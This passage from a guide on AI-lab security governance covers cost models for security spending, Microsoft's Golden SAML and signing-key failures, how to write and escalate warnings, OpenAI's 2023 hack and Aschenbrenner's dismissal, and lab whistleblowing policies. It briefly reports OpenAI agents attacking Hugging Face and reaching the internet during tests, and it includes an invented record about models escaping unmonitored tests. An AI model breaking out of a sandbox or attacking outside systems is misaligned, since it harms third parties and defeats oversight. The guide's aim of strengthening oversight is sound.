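All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab has a 20 per cent chance of a serious breach, which would cost it $10bn. The chance that remains after it spends *z* is

*S* = *v* / (1 + *z*/$100m)

so the first $100m halves the risk to 10 per cent, and the next $100m reduces it to 6.7 per cent. The spending includes the cost of delay. If each week's delay costs the lab $100m, a repair that needs $47m of engineering and holds up a release for three weeks comes to $347m.

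For this curve, the best spending is

*z* = $100m × (√(*vL*/$100m) − 1)

The expected loss, *vL*, is $2bn, or 20 times $100m. The square root of 20 is about 4.47, so the lab should spend about $347m. At that level of spending, its chance of a breach is 4.5 per cent.

The same formula gives a very different answer if the breach would cost society as a whole $50bn, including the lab's own $10bn. The other $40bn might fall on companies that criminals attack with the stolen model, or on a government that loses a military advantage.

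| | Counting the lab's loss only | Counting society's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a breach | $10bn | $50bn |
| Expected loss without further spending | $2bn | $10bn |
| Best spending, including delay | $347m | $900m |
| Chance of a breach that remains | 4.5% | 2% |
| Best spending as a share of the expected loss | 17% | 9% |

Suppose the lab has already spent its $347m when an employee warns of a remaining weakness. Fixing it would cost another $100m, nearly all of it from a one-week delay, and would lower the chance of a breach from 4.5 to about 3.7 per cent. A rational executive would refuse, because the fix would save the lab only an expected $82m, but the public would want the executive to agree, because it would save society an expected $409m. The employee and the executive can therefore agree on these figures and still disagree about what to do, if the employee counts society's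 losses and the executive counts only the lab's.

Now suppose that closer competition doubles the loss from the delay that the same protection causes. Under the formula, the lab's best spending rises to $432m, but its remaining risk also rises, from 4.5 to 6.3 per cent. A lab can therefore truthfully say that it is spending more on security than ever, even as it becomes more vulnerable to theft.

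The example is only an illustration, and its $50bn column goes beyond what Gordon and Loeb intended. They excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, because decision-makers are not indifferent to risk when the stakes are that high. A company that cares about avoiding disaster should spend more than the amount given by the formula. In 2024 Carfora and Orlando concluded in *Application of the Gordon Loeb model to security investment metrics* that companies should consider the worst case as well as the expected net benefit. For the lab in the example, the worst case is losing $10bn. If that would bankrupt it, treating the remaining risk as a cost of $447m (4.5 per cent of $10bn) is misleading.

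The model also treats the company as a single decision-maker. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they left out conflicts between senior management and the security chief, and that their single-period model ignores the advantage of being first to market. The model therefore understates what a company loses by delaying a release. It also doesn't account for the possibility that an executive will earn a bonus for the release and move to another company before the breach.

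In practice nobody knows *v*, and an executive who wants to refuse can always choose a low figure. Writing the estimates down still helps the two sides see what they disagree about. A test attack may settle a dispute over the chance of a breach, but more testing won't help if they differ on whose losses count.

### Andrew Harris's warnings at Microsoft

Microsoft's handling of one employee's warnings is unusually well documented, though the company is not a frontier lab in the sense used here. Andrew Harris worked on a team that responded to hacks of the company's most sensitive customers. While investigating an intrusion in 2016, he began to examine a product that lets people log in once to use both their employer's own servers and its cloud services. He found that an intruder already inside those servers could copy a key and forge cloud log-ins as any user, leaving very little trace. Security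 researchers later named the technique Golden SAML.

Harris reported the weakness to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which flaws the company should fix. According to ProPublica, the centre declined because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own servers. It said the later step to the cloud did not cross a "security boundary", a term it had not yet formally defined. A former member of the centre said its overstretched staff had learned to look for ways to answer "won't fix".

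Harris then went to the managers of the product. By his account, they agreed that the problem was huge but not that Microsoft should hurry to fix it. He proposed telling customers to switch off the single log-in as a temporary measure. Mark Morowczynski, a product manager, objected that a public warning would alert attackers. He also said that the change would stop federal employees from using their smart cards for cloud services and could hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. The single log-in also gave Microsoft an advantage over Okta, a competitor. Harris remembered Morowczynski calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one". Microsoft planned a replacement product but had no clear date for it.

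In late 2017 the security company CyberArk published the technique and demonstrated how to use it. Harris went back to the response centre and the product managers, and got the same answers. In 2018 he and a colleague realised that forged log-ins also bypassed multifactor authentication. He returned to the centre that year and again got the same answer. In March 2019 researchers from another company, Mandiant, presented the attack at a conference and released their tools. Harris resigned in August 2020. The SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had used the technique to steal data from US government agencies, became public four months later. Microsoft then advised customers to switch off the single log-in, and began to offer the replacement in 2022.

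Much of this account depends on Harris's memory, and he now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft. Three former colleagues remembered him complaining about the product team at the time, although they had heard about the refusal from him. The two managers did not return ProPublica's calls. Microsoft did not dispute the details, but said its assessment had gone through multiple reviews and matched the industry consensus. The claim of consensus has some support, since about ten researchers from various companies were also dismissive when CyberArk mentioned the weakness to them before publishing.

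The first refusal may have been rational for Microsoft, because customers would suffer most of the harm from forged log-ins, while Microsoft stood to lose the contract and its advantage over Okta. The company eventually won a share of the Pentagon's business. By the time of ProPublica's story, its share price had risen 106 per cent since the attack became public, largely because of its cloud and AI products.

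The later refusals look more like misjudgement. Once CyberArk had published the technique, silence could no longer keep it from attackers, which removed one of the main objections to a warning. The discovery about multifactor authentication meant that an attack would do more damage, and Mandiant's tools made an attack easier. These developments raised the expected loss, but the decision stayed the same. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that the company's researchers had reviewed CyberArk's information and chosen to focus on other priorities. That was a review of sorts, but Harris heard the same reasons afterwards as he had before.

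Microsoft also misjudged what at least one customer would accept. When Harris explained the weakness to an official at the New York Police Department, the official agreed to switch off the single log-in, accepting some inconvenience to avoid the risk. Other customers might have done the same if they had known.

The decision looks worse in hindsight than it did in 2017. Smith said the hackers used Golden SAML in only 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by early 2021, so an earlier fix would not have stopped the whole campaign.

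### The signing key that Microsoft did not retire

Three years after Harris left, a separate failure gave a government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, reason to examine how Microsoft made such decisions. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the e-mail of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They forged log-ins with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and had meant to retire in March 2021. The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) gives these details.

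Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after a large cloud outage. It did not finish the automatic system meant to take over, and it had no alert for keys that were too old. Another flaw let this key, intended only for consumer accounts, open business and government accounts.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security team had written its own alert, which had given false alarms before. The team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the day after the first signs appeared. An executive who is tired of false alarms might remember that this alert detected a real intrusion.

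The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It found that other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. This is strong evidence of misjudgement, because those companies sold similar services in the same market and still paid for the protection. Microsoft's older systems may have made the work more expensive, but that doesn't explain why the company left key replacement suspended for two years.

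Pausing a procedure that might cause another outage was sensible in the short term, but Microsoft erred by letting the pause continue without finishing the replacement. The board did not report that any employee had warned about the key, so Microsoft postponed a repair rather than ignoring a warning. But postponing a repair is also the most common way to turn down a warning politely. Staff at the response centre often told researchers that the next version of a product would fix a flaw, although that version could be years away.

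The board recommended that Microsoft publish a plan with specific dates and hold senior leaders accountable for it. It also recommended that the company consider putting security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements, and assess risks before releasing any feature. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told employees that when security conflicted with another priority, they should "do security".

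### Paying executives for security

Executives' instructions have limited effect if employees are paid for something else. Former members of the response centre told ProPublica that product managers' pay depended on releasing features that brought in revenue. One of them, Nate Warfield, said people in the cloud division won promotions for new features, not for fixing security bugs.

After the board's report, Microsoft tied part of its top executives' pay to security. Its 2025 proxy statement to shareholders describes a new security category in the executives' annual cash bonuses. The category made up 10 per cent of Nadella's bonus, and the directors awarded him 140 per cent of the target for it, out of a possible 200.

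The security category was a small part of Nadella's pay. His target bonus was $7.5m, of which security made up $750,000, and the category actually paid about $1.05m. He also had a salary of $2.5m and a target stock award of $50m, which depended on revenue growth and on how Microsoft's shares performed against those of other large companies. Security was therefore 1.25 per cent of his $60m target pay.

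The following year, Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6m because of weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?* puts the fall at about $6m, several times the whole security part of his 2025 bonus.

The directors also explained the 2025 score mainly by listing activities, including a security programme with the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, a new scheme for European governments and help for more than 700 rural hospitals. They claimed measurable progress in areas such as protecting identity systems but gave no figures, and they didn't say how quickly Microsoft fixed serious flaws or how many it left open.

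There is no public evidence that the change in pay has reduced breaches or altered how managers treat warnings. Microsoft announced the security programme in November 2023, before the new bonus category, so any improvement could have come from the programme. A bonus for top executives also may not affect the product managers who hear most warnings first. In November 2026 the cloud division announced larger stock awards for its strongest performers. The parts of the memo quoted in Business Today's *'Bigger rewards, tougher reviews'* mention exceptional impact and intense competition, but not security.

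If a lab copies the idea by rewarding a low number of open warnings, it would encourage managers to close warnings without fixing the problem, or to discourage staff from raising them. The share of serious warnings that received a decision by their deadline is harder to manipulate, especially if someone outside the product teams checks a sample. The reward also has to be large enough to compete with the one for releasing on time.

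### A procedure for deciding

The two Microsoft decisions could have gone better without a perfect forecast, but someone had to be responsible for revisiting the question, and something had to make that person do it. A lab can arrange both of these in four steps.

1. Name an owner. One person, not a team or a committee, is responsible for getting the warning decided, and the employee who gave it knows who that is. Harris went from the response centre to the product managers and then to senior managers, who sent him back to the response centre.
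2. Set a deadline for the decision, and another for the repair if the answer is yes. "The next version" is not a deadline. If the date passes without a decision, the matter goes to the owner's superior automatically.
3. If the answer is no, or not yet, write a risk acceptance. It names the person who decided and gives the reason, the estimated chance and size of the loss, and any temporary protection. It has a separate line for losses that would fall on people outside the company. It also records the CISO's opinion, particularly if the CISO disagrees.
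4. State what will reopen the matter. The acceptance expires on a fixed date, and it ends sooner if a specified event occurs, such as an incident of the same kind or the publication of an attack method.

The last step would have helped Harris most. An acceptance written in 2017 could have required the managers to decide again if anyone published the technique, which CyberArk did soon afterwards. Maryland Smith Research similarly notes that the Gordon–Loeb model is static, but its users can update the chance of an attack and the potential loss as they learn more. A lab should usually decide again when it has a more capable model, because that model may be better at escaping a test and more valuable to a thief.

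Below is an example of a completed record, again with invented details.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Monitors do not cover tests of hacking skill |
| Owner | The head of model testing, by name |
| Decision | Continue testing; adding monitors would delay the release by three weeks and cost $20m |
| Estimated chance of an escape | 5% before the release |
| Estimated loss to the lab | $200m |
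| Estimated loss to others | $1bn |
| Temporary protection | An engineer watches network traffic at all hours and can stop any test |
| CISO's opinion | Disagrees; would pause the tests |
| Accepted by | The chief executive, by name |
| Expires | On the release date, or after 30 days if that is sooner |
| Reopens if | An agent reaches the internet, or a more capable model enters testing |

The record shows the basis for the decision. The lab's own expected loss is $10m, less than the $20m cost of the delay. Including losses to others, the expected loss is $60m, so the delay would be worth it if the monitors prevented even half of the escapes. A chief executive may still sign off on the release, but can't claim later that nobody had mentioned people outside the lab, and a director who reads the record will know what to ask.

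The person who signs should have enough authority to bear the consequences, and their main task should not be meeting the release date. This is difficult where one executive runs both products and security, as Thibault Sottiaux reportedly did at OpenAI in November 2026. A second signature from the CISO or a director would help then.

Executives may worry that a written acceptance of a security risk will be used against them in court after a breach. That could happen, since investigators can demand such documents. But a dated record with sensible reasons also protects someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Microsoft could only tell ProPublica that its assessment had gone through multiple reviews. A record from 2017 with the estimates and the names would have been much more convincing.

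The greater danger is that signing becomes routine. If a lab wrote a full record for each of 300 warnings a month, its executives would soon approve the records unread. It should therefore reserve the procedure for weaknesses that could expose weights, important secrets or outside systems, and let line managers decide the rest. Each time an acceptance is renewed, someone more senior than the last signer should have to sign it, so that a repeatedly postponed repair eventually reaches the board.

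## How to write a warning and take it to the board

An executive can decide what to do about a weakness, or sign a risk acceptance, only if someone explains what is exposed, what a repair would cost and when it will be too late to make one. The employee who noticed the weakness often knows most of this, so the warning should include it.

### What to put in the document

A good warning fits on one page and covers seven points.

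1. The asset. Name the thing at risk, such as the weights of one particular model. "Our research" is too broad to protect.
2. The attacker. Say who could exploit the weakness, using RAND's classes as a guide. Far more people can use a gap that is open to a single criminal than one that needs a state's resources.
3. The path. Describe each step from the attacker's starting point to the asset. Microsoft's response centre turned down Andrew Harris's report because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's own servers. A writer who expects that objection can explain how such break-ins happen.
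4. The evidence. Separate what you saw from what you infer, and say what you did not check. Test a weakness only with the security team's permission, because an unauthorised test looks like an attack.
5. The likely harm. List the losses to the lab and to other people separately, since an executive may otherwise count only the lab's.
6. The decision requested. Ask for an action the reader has the authority to order, and give its cost in people and delay. Offer a cheaper temporary measure if there is one.
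7. The date. Tie it to an event, such as the start of a test, so that it doesn't look arbitrary.

### A weak and a strong version

Both of these messages are invented, and they concern the same weakness. The weak version reads:

> I'm getting worried about how we protect our models. Far too many people have access to things they don't need, and the logging is poor. A foreign government could probably get in easily. I've raised this before and nothing has changed. Can we please take security more seriously before something terrible happens?

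The strong version reads:

> Subject: Decision needed by 12 March on access to the new model's weights
>
> The evaluation team uses one shared account to load models. That account can read the storage where we will put the new model's weights on 13 March. Its password is in a script that about 340 employees can open.
>
> A single skilled criminal who took over one of those employees' log-ins could find the password and copy the weights. At one gigabit per second, copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours, and our alarm for large transfers does not cover this storage.
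>
> On 3 March, with the security team's permission, I used the password to list the files there, but I did not open or copy any. I found no sign of misuse, but the logs go back only 30 days. The security team has the script's location, which I have left out of this e-mail.
>
> We could not get stolen weights back. A competitor could use them, and criminals could remove the safeguards and use the model against other companies.
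>
> Please approve two repairs. Changing the password and taking it out of the script needs one engineer for a day and delays nothing. Replacing the shared account with individual ones needs two engineers for a week and delays testing by three days. If you decide against either, please tell me who has accepted the risk and when they will look at it again.

An executive who receives the weak version can't tell whether the problem affects one system or fifty, whom to assign to it, or what a repair would cost. The weak version also asks for nothing specific, so a reply saying that the company takes security seriously would be a complete answer.

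With the strong version, the executive can have the security team confirm the facts within the hour, approve the password change that day and consider the three-day delay separately. The executive can still refuse, but then a named person will have refused a particular repair. The strong version is also easier to prove wrong. If the lab encrypts the files and the shared account has no key, an engineer can point this out at once, before anyone wastes a week on the warning.

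Some weaknesses are harder to demonstrate. The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives in 2026 were warning about a gap in test monitoring before anyone had exploited it. In such a case, the evidence might be a list of the tests that ran without monitors, or the result of an authorised exercise in which a harmless imitation of an escape went unnoticed.

### When to go above a manager

A manager or the security team can settle most warnings. An employee has good reason to take a warning higher if the manager has no authority to order the repair, lets the requested date pass without a decision, or refuses to fix a weakness that exposes model weights, important secrets or other organisations' systems. The employee can do this without thinking the manager is acting in bad faith. If an attack is in progress, the employee should call the security team's on-call staff first and write the document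 afterwards.

Many refusals are spoken, or sound like a promise to look at the problem next quarter. The employee should record what they heard the same day, in a short message such as this invented one:

> Thank you for talking this through. I understand that you want to keep the shared account until after the release, because replacing it would delay testing. I think the risk is too high to wait, so I plan to send my note of 4 March to the CISO on Monday. Please correct anything I have misunderstood.

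The message gives the manager a chance to reconsider and keeps the escalation from coming as a surprise. Even if the manager doesn't reply, it records what the employee understood at the time. The employee should keep it on the lab's systems, because forwarding it to a private account may break the rules on confidential information and give the lab a separate reason to dismiss them. An employee who expects a dispute should ask a lawyer what they may keep.

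### What to share, and with whom

The closer readers are to the repair, the more technical detail they need.

| Reader | What to send | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Security team | The full path and all the evidence, through a restricted channel | Nothing relevant |
| Line manager and senior executives | The one-page warning | Passwords and exact locations |
| Directors | The one-page warning, with a list of who received it, when, and what they answered | Steps an attacker could follow |
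| Outside assessors hired by the lab | Whatever their written terms cover | Anything else, until a named manager agrees in writing |
| Researchers elsewhere, friends, former colleagues | Only what the company has cleared | Internal documents, even redacted ones |

Even people whose job includes talking to outsiders can get into trouble. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team in autumn 2026. One of them, the researcher Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR in its study of the Hugging Face breach. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, said she was told it was because she had accessed an executive's e-mail. According to her, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'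 firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the breach.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, but documents could have helped either side. A written list of what METR was allowed to receive would show whether Korbak went beyond it, and a dated request to the IT department would support Wang.

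### The 2023 hack of OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is the best-known example of an employee taking a security warning to a frontier lab's directors. It followed a breach in early 2023, when a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where staff discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, two people told the New York Times, in a story carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Reuters later reported that the stolen details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI replied that the hacker had accessed only Slack channels available to the whole company, according to NDTV. Both statements can be true, because staff may have discussed GPT-4 in those channels.

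OpenAI executives told employees about the hack at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, but they did not tell the public or law enforcement. The news made some employees afraid that China could steal the company's technology too, and they began to question how seriously OpenAI took security. Because the executives kept the matter inside the company, only the staff and directors could press them for changes.

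### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on making future AI systems safe. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises his account, which he gave in a podcast interview in June 2024. In 2023 he wrote a memo saying that the company's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly called it helpful. A few weeks later, he said, there was a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

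By his account, the directors then pressed management about security, and management made clear it was very unhappy with him for going to them. Human resources (HR) gave him an official warning. He said HR also told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

That November the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who did not sign a letter calling for his return. OpenAI had a lawyer question Aschenbrenner before dismissing him in April 2024. He said the lawyer asked about the right level of security for advanced AI, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he did during the conflict between the board and Altman.

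OpenAI's stated reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. "I shared that with three external researchers for feedback. That's the leak," he said of a brainstorming document on safety and security, as quoted in NDTV's *The former employee was questioned by a lawyer about his views*. He said he had removed the sensitive information first, and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI. The company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by 2027–2028. He considered that date public because OpenAI had already announced that it wanted to solve alignment within four years. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than given another warning.

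In its original story, The Information reported that OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. It relied on one person with knowledge of the situation and could not say what either had leaked. It also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. Company politics is therefore another possible motive, and Aschenbrenner called his dismissal politically motivated. But OpenAI dismissed Izmailov on the same ground, which suggests that it may simply have been enforcing its rules on leaks.

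OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security.

| Point | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| He raised security concerns inside the company | Yes | Yes | Agreed |
| He sent the memo to directors | Yes | Did not deny it in its reply | Undisputed; Reuters and the Times also report it |
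| HR gave him a warning for doing so | Yes | Did not address it in its reply | Rests on his account |
| He sent a document to outside researchers | Yes | Yes, and called it a leak | Agreed |
| The document contained sensitive information | No | Yes | Disputed |
| The memo contributed to his dismissal | Yes | No | Disputed |

The order of events is also unclear. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. Aschenbrenner said it happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he already worked there. They can't both be right about the same incident, so he may have meant a later one that never became public, or one side may have misremembered. Reuters and the Times both connect his message to the directors with the hack that took details of OpenAI's technology. If the directors already knew about that hack, the memo mainly added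 an employee's opinion that the defences were still weak.

An outsider would need to see the shared document, the HR warning and any notes of the final meeting to determine the cause of the dismissal. Even those might not give a simple answer, since OpenAI could have sincerely regarded the document as a leak and still have punished it more severely because of the memo.

Going to the board did inform the directors, who, if Aschenbrenner is right, asked management questions they would not otherwise have asked. It may also be why he lost his job. Another employee can lower that risk by asking the company's lawyers in writing how to contact directors, telling the responsible executive before contacting them (unless that executive is part of the problem), and keeping documents on the same subject inside the company. OpenAI could cite a leak only because Aschenbrenner had sent something outside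 the company. These precautions won't stop an employer determined to retaliate, but they leave it with fewer acceptable reasons to cite.

### What directors can do with a warning

The easiest response for a board is to ask management for a report that answers specific questions by a fixed date, and this can have more effect than it seems. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman in May 2026 that the committee had often asked for more information before a final review, which had delayed models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, quotes his testimony in its September review of the company.

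Directors can also commission a review by people who don't report to the executives concerned, and should set its scope themselves. OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood Research could study, and the earlier signs of trouble fell outside it.

The most forceful option is to delay a release. The directors then need to say what would end the delay, such as an independent test showing that the repair works. Otherwise they will face pressure every week to lift it.

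Boards often do none of this. Directors are usually part-time, and they have to divide their attention between a warning about one storage system and the company's finances and lawsuits. They also get most of their information from management, including the managers who may have rejected the warning. In 2023 OpenAI's directors heard about the hack from the executives. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, management resented the directors learning something from an employee instead.

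Many directors also can't judge a technical claim for themselves. They will probably ask the CISO, who may already have said no. OpenAI's committee is better equipped than most to judge such claims, since in 2024 its members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. But an expert director still needs time and staff to check what management reports.

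An employee should therefore ask the board for the smallest step that would settle the matter. In the invented example, the directors could ask for a list of every shared account that can read model weights, and have someone outside the evaluation team check it. The request takes one paragraph in the minutes, and the answer will show whether the directors need to do more.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

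In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of a nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI describes the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board. The committee oversees safety and security in the company's development and release of models, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions in this area. It can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

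On safety and security issues, the company's board and the committee must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is the most useful clause for an employee whose manager has refused a repair because of the release date. It doesn't bind a product manager, but a director may not reject a security repair because the delay would reduce sales, and the employee can say so in the warning.

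The memorandum gives staff no route of their own to the committee. Kolter, who is not on the company's board, may attend all its meetings and receives the safety and security information it gets. If management doesn't tell the company's board about a weakness, Kolter won't learn of it through this arrangement either.

The committee's best-known power, stopping a release, also comes too late for some weaknesses. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone had to decide whether to release them. The committee's oversight of model development could cover such tests, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security".

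The committee could get help with this work. Under the memorandum, the nonprofit can ask for the company's staff and technology free of charge where it reasonably needs them for its mission, and the nonprofit's board has the final say if the two disagree. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to oversight. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second.

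Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter testified the following May that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, which is some evidence against Weissman's claim. But the published extracts don't include the dates, the models or the reasons, so the requests may have had nothing to do with security.

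The committee's clearest involvement in a security matter came after the damage was done. In July 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the review of the Hugging Face breach (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee in May or June that agents were reaching the internet, or whether the committee ever received the employees' e-mails about monitoring.

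### Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the papers Anthropic filed before its planned share listing. Under the share structure proposed in those papers, the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

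The trust also advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI risks. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. The trust's members would probably need technical advice to judge a flaw in a storage system.

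| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's board | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over a release | Can halt it | Can instruct or replace the chief executive | None directly; can replace a majority of directors |
| What it has to weigh | Only the mission | The mission, shareholders' interests and the people the company affects | The company's mission, through its choice of directors and its advice |
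| Publicly known use on a security matter | Oversaw the review of the Hugging Face breach; reasons for two requested delays not public | None | None |

Anthropic's directors are allowed to put security ahead of revenue, and the company warns investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. But the directors may also consider revenue, so an Anthropic employee, unlike an OpenAI employee, can't rule out arguments based on it. It is not public whether the board or the trust had asked for the training delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026.

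An Anthropic employee with an urgent warning should write to the board, because it can act before the next release. The trust is a better place to report that the directors have repeatedly ignored such warnings, because its main power is to replace directors.

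## How to build an internal channel that gets an answer

Few employees will write to the board about a shared password, but an internal channel gives them a less drastic way around a manager who won't act. A lab can open one with only a web form and somebody to read it. It is harder to get each report to someone who can judge it and has no reason to play it down, and then to tell the employee what that person decided.

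### What the labs have published

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its reporting policy, which it replaced with a longer version in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, had criticised the first version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the second as the most comprehensive from any frontier lab. AIWI had made 13 recommendations, and found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received the recommendations.

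In its new policy, OpenAI (2026) treats misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" differently, and a security warning could be either. Misconduct includes breaking the company's security rules, such as by bypassing access controls. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest before assigning an investigator, and normally updates the person who made the report within 30 days.

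OpenAI's policy includes weaknesses in monitoring as an example of a safety concern. OpenAI sets no deadlines for handling safety concerns and states that the process is not a formal investigation. The compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may take the matter to senior leaders or the Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that it is a business decision made "with appropriate stakeholder involvement".

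A report that a colleague keeps model weights on a laptop would therefore start an investigation. This channel would probably have given the two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about test monitoring only a review. Because executives had already chosen to keep to the schedule, the reviewers could have closed the case by confirming that the right people had made the decision. The employees' best argument would have been that the executives lacked information.

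Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's own rules for managing the risks of its models, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Staff can report anonymously through software from NAVEX, an outside company. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. A security weakness qualifies if it breaks an RSP commitment. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

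Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published no full whistleblowing policy by January 2026, according to AIWI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found fragments of a policy at Google DeepMind and Meta in the July edition of its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). xAI told the institute that it had a private policy for its own employees only (*Indicator Survey Responses 01*, 2025).

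In the table, "unpublished" means the lab has not released a full policy that would settle the point, although a code of conduct may mention it.

| Point | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document | Full policy | Policy on RSP breaches only | Alphabet's code of conduct | Code of conduct, harassment policy | None |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes | Unpublished | Has an integrity line; details unpublished | Unpublished |
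| Who handles them | Compliance team | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Check for conflicts of interest | For misconduct; none stated for safety concerns | Only for reports about the officer | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Deadlines | Two business days and 30 days for misconduct; none for safety concerns | None in AIWI's account | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
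| Feedback to the reporter | Yes, when the case closes | None in AIWI's account | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Report to directors | Individual cases, if staff escalate them | None in AIWI's account | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Appeal | None stated | None in AIWI's account | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

An unpublished policy isn't necessarily a bad one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an overall average of 4.9, slightly above OpenAI's 4.8 and Anthropic's 4.7, while Meta got 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Google scored 10, the highest mark given, for the range of people its policy protects, but only 2 for making the policy easy to find. The institute gave these marks before Anthropic and OpenAI released their current policies, so they are little guide to how the companies rank today.

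### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the California law that also limits labs' confidentiality agreements, requires large developers to have "a reasonable internal process through which a covered employee may anonymously disclose information", as quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Covered employees are those responsible for dealing with the risk of the most serious incidents. They can use the process if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

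The same subsection, 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code, requires the company to give the person who made the report a monthly update on the investigation and on what it has done in response. The company must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025).

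The subsection sets no deadline for a decision and does not require an independent investigator or an appeal. A lab could arguably comply by sending "we are still looking into it" every month for a year.

AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to monthly updates, quarterly reports, or a separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things anyway. The company goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because anyone who works for it can use its anonymous line.

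### Taking in reports

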